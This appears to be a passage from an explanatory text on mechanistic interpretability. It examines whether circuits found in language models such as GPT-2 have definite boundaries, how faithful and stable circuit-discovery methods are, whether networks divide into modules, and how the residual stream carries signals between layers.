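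Their diagram contains only attention heads, but every experiment on it left the MLPs running. When the researchers removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The diagram therefore lists the 26 attention heads that matter, but those heads could not complete the sentence without the MLPs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. They wrote *F*(*M*) for the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) for the circuit's. To measure *F*(*C*), they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

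*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10, a gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| of 0.46. They therefore report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for one task, and either is enough. A researcher who finds only the first will measure perfect faithfulness. But if the researcher removes that circuit from the full model, the model still does the task, while removing it from the proposed circuit leaves nothing. A complete circuit *C* should therefore behave like the model *M* even after the same parts are removed from both. For every subset *K* of *C*, *F*(*C* without *K*) should be close to *F*(*M* without *K*).

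The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire effect.

*Minimality* requires every part to be necessary. Removing a part may have no effect if another part does the same job, so the researchers tested each part after first removing a suitable set of the others. Removing the tested part always changed the result by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference.

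These criteria can give different boundaries. The researchers tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was better than the full circuit. It was worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole groups, but their search for the worst subsets found similarly large failures in both circuits. Completeness is the main argument for setting the boundary at 26 heads, but the 26 heads don't fully pass that test.

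### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several methods. ACDC goes through the network from output to input, patches each connection, and discards those that barely affect the result. Subnetwork probing instead uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, with an objective that favours removing parts and penalises changes to the model's output.

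Patching connections one by one is slow in a large network, so edge attribution patching estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the difference between a connection's activations on two texts by the gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, this scores all the connections with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

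The estimate can be badly wrong when the response isn't linear. Suppose the output equals an activation when the activation is positive, and is zero otherwise. If the activation is −1 on the first text and 2 on the second, patching would change the output from 0 to 2. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so multiplying it by the change in activation gives an estimated effect of 3 × 0 = 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over steps between the two texts. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so its average is ⅔ and the estimate is 3 × ⅔ = 2, the correct value.

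All these methods need a cutoff or something equivalent, and the choice can matter a lot. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit of learned features in a Gemma model with a faithfulness of only 0.07, where 1 matches the full model. Lowering the cutoff admitted more features and moved the score towards 1, but slowly and with reversals. Another circuit, in the small model Pythia-70m, had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its preference for the right continuation was more than three times as strong as the full model's. This can happen if the cutoff excludes parts that push against the right continuation, as negative name movers do.

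An exhaustive search would avoid some of these shortcuts, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the problem are intractable, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Trained networks may be easier than the worst cases, and a circuit can exist even if it is hard to find. But a researcher who reports a circuit usually can't prove that there is no smaller one.

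### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure for the name circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller and colleagues list six choices in such a measurement, including whether to remove whole heads or single connections and what to put in their place. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed connections, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%. They find this concerning because their test matches the original claim more closely. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another text instead of an average over many texts, and also when they removed the parts outside the circuit at every token position.

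A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing one average by the other gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

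On real sentences the percentages varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues worry that a circuit could match the model on average while failing on many individual sentences. Wu and colleagues later argued that most of the extreme values are harmless. They tend to occur when the full model's preference is weak, so the calculation divides by a small number, as with the second sentence above. This explains the outliers, but it gives researchers no basis for choosing between removing heads and removing connections.

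Some of these choices change the task being studied. Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) removes any signal it carries that the next word should be a name, while replacing the output with its average over similar sentences (mean ablation) keeps that signal. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model picks the name.

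They found the same ambiguity in a network that was compiled from source code to calculate what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with the one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit only under the first test. When the researchers defined the correct circuit by the same kind of ablation that the search methods used, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly. This network has a circuit with definite boundaries only after someone has specified the test.

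### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the model is to outperform the circuit. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence*: after the circuit has gone, the rest of the network's performance should have no statistical connection to the full model's.
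- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They tested two circuits in compiled networks and four that other researchers had found in trained ones. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes texts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

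| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

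We would expect this pattern if boundaries were sharp in compiled networks and blurred in larger trained ones, though six circuits are a small sample. Some of the failures are also weak evidence about how useful a circuit is. A circuit that reproduced 87% of the model's preference on every sentence would be slightly worse than the model every time, so it would fail the equivalence test as clearly as a circuit that did nothing. A pass means only that the tests found no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one.

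On easier tests, the trained circuits did much better. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing a random tenth of a network is likely to cut at least one important path. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network.

Researchers have clearly found parts of GPT-2 that matter for these tasks, but the exact boundaries they drew around those parts are less convincing. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

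### New prompts, new circuits

If a circuit is a real part of the network, researchers should find roughly the same circuit when they search again with different examples. They usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, the overlap is 80 / 120 = 0.67.

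Méloux, who led the study that counted explanations for the XOR network, later tested with Portet and Peyrard how stable circuits are in language models. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), compares a circuit to a statistic calculated from a sample. Researchers may get a different circuit from different sentences, much as pollsters would get a slightly different result from different voters. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and searched again with each one. They also paraphrased prompts and varied the search settings. Nearly all these changes produced very different circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

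Some of the variation existed before any search began, because the exact effect of patching a single connection differed greatly between sentences of the same kind. The gradient-based estimates added more noise, and choosing which connections to keep magnified it. With a cutoff of 0.1, for example, a connection with an average score of 0.101 is in the circuit and one with 0.099 is out, although swapping in a few different sentences could easily reverse them.

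Better methods can reduce this instability. Wu and colleagues improved EAP-IG by weighting each gradient according to how far the activation moves at that step. Circuits found with the new method on separate samples overlapped about as much as before, and often more.

Rewording the prompts can change the circuit. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over all the sentences would combine the two groups into one circuit that few of the sentences use.

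This result is compatible with definite boundaries. The model may have two fairly distinct circuits, and "subject-verb agreement" may be the wrong name for what either one does. Wu and colleagues mention another team's proposal to look for a circuit for each template instead of each task. They object that people can phrase a task in countless ways, so researchers could never be sure they had found all its circuits.

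Circuits can also work well on prompts other than the ones used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits' scores across different versions of a task. The choice of prompts hardly mattered among three verbal phrasings, where circuits found on any one scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the other two. Among seven formats of increasing complexity, it determined whether researchers found a working circuit at all. A circuit found on the simplest format scored no more than 0.06 on any of the seven, including its own, while one found on a format of middling complexity scored between 0.91 and 1.09 on all of them.

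### Guarantees of stability

Researchers can also design a search to keep only the stable parts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat an existing search many times, each time deleting a random selection of the examples. A part that nearly every run includes is certified as in, one that nearly every run excludes is certified as out, and the method makes no decision about the rest. If each example has a probability *p* of being deleted, and a decision needs more than a share *τ* of the runs, it is guaranteed to survive any *r* changes to the set of examples, where

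*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.95, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.7, so *r* = 5. Adding, removing or replacing up to five examples, in any combination, cannot change the certified decisions. Because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

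The certified circuits were also smaller and often more accurate. In GPT-2, they had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary circuits, with the same or better accuracy. In an image classifier, the method kept a neuron for teeth in the circuit for African crocodiles but left out one for birds, which had presumably been included because of the particular photographs used. This is good evidence that circuits can have a stable core even when their boundaries are unstable.

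However, a guarantee for five changes doesn't cover a new template that rewords every prompt. It also applies to the search's output, so any mistake the underlying method makes in every run will be certified too.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for chance results. If a researcher tests 1,000 locations unrelated to emotion and accepts any result that had at most a 5% chance of occurring by accident, about 50 will look significant.

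Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Although the network had never learned anything about reviews, several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with some accuracy. As with the sparse autoencoders in the previous section, random weights can preserve information about which words are in a text, and a probe can learn to use it.

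This experiment tested correlations and probes, so it doesn't show that circuit searches fail in the same way. For circuits, the paper cites the earlier study of tiny networks, in which even random networks had multiple incompatible explanations. Searching for the circuit behind a real behaviour of a language model has one safeguard that probing lacks, because the model must show the behaviour before anyone can trace it. GPT-2 with random weights would have no reliable preference for "Anna", so Wang and colleagues would have had very little to trace.

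Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues suggest also running every method on a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a better result. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call the test a "very low bar" because it would not help researchers choose between two circuits that both do better than the random network.

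### Where the boundaries are clearer

Induction heads are the best example of a circuit that formed without any special design. Shi and colleagues found that, among the trained circuits, their induction circuit came closest to the ideal. Researchers can test for the same mechanism in other models by repeating a sequence of random tokens and checking whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and whether it raises that token's logit. Since the tokens are random, the test doesn't depend on the wording of a template. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, also describe how induction heads form suddenly during training, along with a sharp drop in errors. This is easier to explain if the parts of the mechanism work as a unit.

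Wang and colleagues used this test to identify two induction heads in their name circuit. In the name task, however, the heads' output marks the position of the repeated name instead of predicting what follows it. The researchers could not tell from the mechanism alone what the heads contribute to a particular behaviour.

Another option is to train a network so that its circuits are easier to separate. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. A zero weight is much more like a missing wire than a weak connection is, because it stays zero whichever ablation method researchers choose.

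The results show that a language model can have small, understandable circuits, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the training method ruled out most of the connections that make circuits hard to separate. The researchers describe their models as extremely expensive to train and run, and doubt that anyone will train the most advanced models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and have preliminary results from using sparse models to explain an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse training makes a model use the same circuit for every template, and found no strong evidence that it does.

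Anthropic's attribution graphs, which appeared earlier in the example of adding 36 and 59, replace the model's MLPs with transcoders in the analysis but leave the original model unchanged. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Their features are easier to interpret than people thought neurons were.

Transcoders do not predict an MLP's output perfectly, so each graph contains error nodes for whatever they miss. For example, if an MLP adds 10 to the residual stream in some direction and the features account for 7, an error node supplies the other 3. The total matches the original model, but nobody knows what the 3 represents. The graphs also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying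 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from these successes.

Each graph covers only one prompt, so it avoids the mistake of averaging over sentences that use different circuits. It also marks where the explanation is incomplete, which a list of 26 heads does not. But a graph for one prompt may not show how the model processes a paraphrase.

### What makes a circuit one thing?

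An amplifier is a single unit because it has a function, it has few connections to the rest of the device, and engineers can use the same design elsewhere. For an amplifier, these criteria usually give the same boundary, but in a trained network they can give different ones. A circuit defined by its function changes with the definition of the task, and one defined by its connections depends on the chosen cutoff. Researchers who look for parts that recur across many sentences may find two groups where they expected one.

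The boundary also depends on the level of detail researchers choose, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that they usually assume each of the smallest parts performs only one operation. In *What is a circuit?*, an online forum discussion, someone asks how crisp the circuits in networks are, and the reply is "Generally, not crisp." The person replying also doubts that circuits describe networks well enough for anyone to list all of a network's circuits.

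A circuit is usually defined as a subgraph responsible for a behaviour, but this definition doesn't include a rule for deciding when two subgraphs are the same circuit. Researchers could say that GPT-2 small has two circuits for subject-verb agreement, that it has one circuit with two branches, or that subject-verb agreement is two different tasks with one name. All three descriptions fit the measured overlaps, and researchers who disagree about them may still agree about what the network does.

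## Are networks divided into modules that do separate jobs?

A laptop has a battery, a keyboard and a memory card. Each does one job, and an owner can replace any of them without understanding the others. If neural networks divided in the same way, researchers could study one part at a time, even if they couldn't identify the exact boundaries of every circuit.

Trained networks divide into modules to some degree, but the parts researchers find usually interact strongly with the rest of the network. The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model have the clearest boundaries, but they mostly don't do the jobs their name suggests.

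### Rooms and cubicles

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example was a building divided into rooms by well-insulated walls, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the whole building is the same temperature.

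Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Similarly, if a network were nearly decomposable, a researcher could summarise what each module passes on and ignore the rest of its contents.

Simon's definition concerns only how strongly parts interact. A structural module is a group of neurons with large weights between them and small weights to other neurons. A functional module does a separable job, so removing it ruins that job and leaves others intact. A network can have one kind without the other. For example, two groups of neurons can be weakly connected to each other and still do the same job.

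Simon used a parable to explain why builders use subassemblies. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus finishes 44 watches in every million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

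Gradient descent doesn't need modules to protect unfinished work, as a watchmaker might, because every step starts with a complete network and adjusts all the weights together. If a connection between two would-be modules slightly reduces the error, training keeps it.

Modules may form for indirect reasons. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) describes a "functional-necessity view", in which separate parts keep computations learned at the same time from interfering with one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether the pressure to avoid interference is strong enough to produce modules.

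### Clusters of weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They drew each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the lines between them. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into 12 groups, *X*₁ to *X*₁₂, and they measured the quality of the division with a quantity called the n-cut:

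n-cut = *W*₁/*V*₁ + *W*₂/*V*₂ + … + *W*₁₂/*V*₁₂

Here *V*ᵢ is the total connection weight at the neurons in group *i*, and *W*ᵢ is the part of it that leads outside the group. Dividing the n-cut by 12 therefore gives the average share of a group's weight that leads outside it. In a network with clean modules, this share would be close to zero.

An algorithm can find some grouping in almost any set of weights, so the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again to see how much of the clustering depends on where training put the weights. The table converts their n-cuts into shares. Pruning removes most of the connections, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

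| Network | Weight crossing boundaries after training | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| MLP for handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
| The same, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| The same, trained with dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional network for digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, a large image classifier | 34% | 35% |

The differences for the MLPs are reliable, since every MLP was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions. But even in the best case, 70% of the weight at a typical group's neurons is on connections to neurons outside the group. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of its ten networks trained on small colour photographs without dropout, five were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

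The task also matters. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to add two handwritten digits shown side by side. These networks could process each digit separately before combining the results, and they differed more from their shuffled versions than networks shown two copies of the same digit did.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups GPT-2's attention heads into communities according to the channels between them. Of the 144 heads, 133 form one connected graph, which an algorithm split into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. The split has a modularity score of 0.283, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance, given how many links each head has. If larger communities have proportionally more links, the expected share is about 21%, so roughly half the link weight is inside communities and half is between them.

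Algorithms that look for communities also find them in random graphs, so a score of 0.283 means little unless it is compared with the score after the links are shuffled. The communities only partly match known jobs. All five induction heads were in the same community in each of ten runs. Two of the three name mover heads from the circuit for Anna and Tom were always in that community too, but the third never was.

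### Learning to add twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for functional modules in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They argued that neurons, like wires, can carry signals for several functions, so they studied individual weights. After training a network, they froze its weights and trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask has to preserve the network's performance on one subtask while deleting as many weights as possible. Inverting the mask deletes exactly the weights that the subtask needed.

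One study tested two properties that engineers expect of modules. The first is specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights. A network trained to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, was mostly specialised. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the input and output.

The other property is reuse, meaning that the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. Researchers trained networks to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice, but the networks learned addition separately for each sum. When the researchers deleted the weights needed for *a* + *b* from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on *c* + *d* stayed at 100%. In a feedforward network,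 accuracy after the deletion was 20% on *a* + *b* and 94% on *c* + *d*.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network struggles to share one adder between two pairs of numbers because moving information is difficult. The network would have to bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, then send the answers to different outputs. The weights that move a number also transform it, so learning a second adder may be easier.

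In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick asked whether networks divide a single task into subtasks. They trained image classifiers to find the odd one out of four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only the combination.

Researchers trained a mask to find a subnetwork for "inside", then ran two tests. If the network handles "inside" in a separate module, the subnetwork alone should do better on pictures that break the "inside" rule than on those that break the "touching" rule, and the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern. Many networks passed both tests, including small language models on grammatical tasks, but some results were mixed. For example, when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, one type of network had a small, separable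 part for touching, but its method for number was more spread out.

A mask can also create a function that the network never separated, because there are so many subnetworks to search. Lepori and colleagues checked this by repeating the search in networks with random weights. Their results differed significantly from the random ones in all but three sets, one of which was the set for number. This is good evidence that some networks separate some subtasks, although researchers have to name the subtasks before they can look for them.

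### The same heads in different tasks

Attention heads offer better evidence of reuse. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They then gave the model a list of objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. By their count, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same in both tasks.

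In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy one item from a list of candidates. The tasks differ mainly in the step between these, where the name task uses heads that reduce attention to the wrong name and the colour task uses heads that gather information about which object the question mentions.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the name task were also active here, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence for modules than the overlap alone, because an engineer who understood a module in one device might repair another in the same way.

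This seems to conflict with the finding that networks learned addition twice, but the difference may come from the tasks' inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were. In GPT-2, names and colours both enter as tokens, pass through the same residual stream and leave as logits over the same vocabulary.

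Not every pair of tasks shares heads. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than and name circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially none in common. When several tasks do share a head, it often produces a different output for each, according to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026). *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that both the facts a head responds to and its effect on later components may change with the task.

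The measured overlap also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it studied in Llama-3.2-3B, and 14 were entire MLP blocks. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same MLP block will appear to share a part. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

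### Brain networks and rotated axes

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about large models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Language models used overlapping neurons for tasks from the same domain and distinct neurons for tasks from different domains. The researchers suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

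*Pre-carved Niches* tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and compared lists of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to each task. For two tasks in the same domain, the shared neurons made up on average 12.9% of all the neurons on either list. If each list had 1,000 neurons, about 230 would be on both, compared with about one by chance. But most of the important neurons differ between two tasks in the same domain, and the overlap doesn't show that the domains interact weakly or that a model could lose one domain and keep the others.

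The number of modules can also depend on the researchers' choices. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small Qwen model into a preset number of groups. With 10 groups, it finds one for writing. With 20, that group divides into creative, formal and professional writing. The paper interprets this as a hierarchy, which is possible, but the result doesn't show how many modules the network has.

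Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no single division of a network is the true one and that researchers should judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Simon also considered it somewhat arbitrary where scientists stop dividing a system. But the choice isn't completely arbitrary, because some divisions separate many more strongly interacting parts than others.

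Researchers may also be missing modules because they look at individual neurons rather than combinations of them. Suppose the content of a picture raises the activations of two neurons equally, while its style raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both properties, but the sum of their activations depends only on content, and the difference depends only on style. Removing the sum would erase the content and leave the style intact.

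In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish three standards for modularity. The strictest requires separate jobs to use separate neurons. A looser one allows researchers to rotate the axes first, as in the example, and the loosest allows other linear maps within a limit. Many networks that failed the strictest standard passed a looser one. In language models, for instance, the researchers could disrupt syntax and meaning separately by removing different directions, even though the two used overlapping sets of neurons.

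Looser standards are easier to pass, and the earlier results on nonlinear maps showed that researchers can find almost anything with a flexible enough map. Saha and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how flexible their maps are and testing the results by removing directions. The modules they find can be functional without being structural, in which case an engineer looking at the wiring would not see them.

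### A mixture of experts

A mixture of experts, like the Qwen model whose neurons Goodfire studied, has boundaries that its designers chose. In each layer, a small router decides which experts process each token. The router multiplies the token's vector *h* by a learned matrix to give each expert a score. In the usual design, it selects the *k* experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights *g*ᵢ that add up to 1, and computes

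output = *g*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*h*)

where *E*₁ to *E*ₖ are the selected experts. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, selects two of eight. The purpose is to save computing power, since the other six do no work for that token. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a reversed design, in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens.

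The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so the tokens in one sentence about chemistry may pass through all eight of a layer's experts. The word "expert" misleadingly suggests a specialist in a subject such as chemistry or law, used only for questions on that subject.

Mixtral's developers looked for specialists in their 2024 report, using texts from different sources. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), they found little systematic difference between the sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* reports a similar pattern in its own measurements, where most experts received tokens from a source at or below the rate for the whole collection. If experts specialised in whole fields, a few would receive many of the tokens from each source and the others almost none. The paper contrasts such specialists with experts that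 each cover a scattered set of very small domains. It acknowledges that the real domains could cut across the sources, but would still expect some of them to match.

Training may also make experts less likely to specialize in broad subjects. Developers usually add an objective that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. If half the training text were computer code, a single code expert would have to process half the tokens, so this objective would push the router to divide the code among several experts.

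Some recent studies find specialists, but with narrower jobs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one expert in the model ERNIE that processes words such as "and", "or" and "that", and one in the model OLMoE that processes legal citations. Other experts join word fragments or keep formatting valid. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts so small that each reads one direction and writes one direction. Its router separates tokens by grammatical class, but context also affects its choices. When a given word appeared in a different context, 86% of the experts that processed it changed.

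The size of the experts may explain part of the disagreement. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer, compared with Mixtral's eight. If a layer performs hundreds of small jobs, each of eight experts has to do dozens of them, and the tokens routed to it will look like a mixture.

### Training for modules

If ordinary training doesn't produce clean modules, researchers can try to encourage them. Filan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards networks for dividing easily into groups, and tested it on small MLPs trained on handwritten digits.

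| Training | Weight crossing boundaries | The same after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| With the extra term | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
| With the extra term, then pruned | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the method reduces accuracy only slightly, but this holds only without pruning, and those networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled versions. With pruning, the extra term produced more distinct groups, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

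A method that took less computation worked better. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training and pruning, only 48% of the weight crossed module boundaries in an MLP for digits, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks. It also encourages only structural modules, because the random tags have no connection to any job.

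Gradient routing, a method published in 2024, also assigns jobs to parts of a network. Developers label some of the training data and let that data update only the parts they choose. For example, they could let texts about dangerous chemistry change only certain neurons, then delete those neurons after training. But someone has to label the data, and any examples they miss will also train the rest of the network.

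Some data doesn't belong to any one module. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses languages with different scripts to make specialisation as easy as possible, but digits and punctuation appear in all of them. Its reference router, the standard for specialisation, sends a token to a language's experts if the token clearly belongs to that language, and lets other tokens go to any expert.

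## Do layers form a pipeline, and is the residual stream a communication channel?

Even without clean modules, a network could divide its work by depth. A transformer's layers run one after another, like the stages of a pipeline. But they all add to the same residual stream, which suggests a shared communication channel.

Language models mostly keep working when researchers remove or reorder their middle layers. A pipeline would stop if it lost a stage, but a shared channel would still carry the other signals if it lost a sender, so the channel is the better metaphor. However, it also suggests that messages have intended recipients, and the architecture doesn't specify any.

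### Virtual weights and bandwidth

Since a layer can read what any earlier layer added to the stream, Elhage and colleagues calculate a direct connection between any two layers. Leaving aside the rescaling step, they multiply the matrix that the earlier layer writes with by the matrix that the later layer reads with:

*W*(virtual) = *W*(read, later) × *W*(write, earlier)

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and an early neuron writes along the direction (0.6, 0.8). When its activation is 5, it adds (3, 4) to the stream. A later neuron that reads along (0, 1) receives 4 from it, and one that reads along (0.8, −0.6) receives 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The virtual weights are 0.8 and 0, so the early neuron is connected to the first of these later neurons but not the second, although both take the whole stream as input.

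A neuron that reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (−0.6, −0.8) could erase the signal. It would receive 5 and add (−3, −4), leaving nothing for later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, and compared it to "memory management", since it would free dimensions for other uses. Part of their evidence was neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Such weights show that a neuron can erase a signal, but it may do so only in certain contexts, or for some reason other than saving space.

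"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the residual stream's dimensions as something like "bandwidth" and predicts that they will be in high demand. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. These 36,864 neurons share a stream of 768 dimensions, so there are 48 neurons per dimension. Halfway through the network, 24 neurons per dimension have written to the stream and 24 have yet to read from it. There are about 620 million pairs of neurons in which one is in an earlier layer than the other, and any signal between them has to pass through the same 768 numbers at each token.

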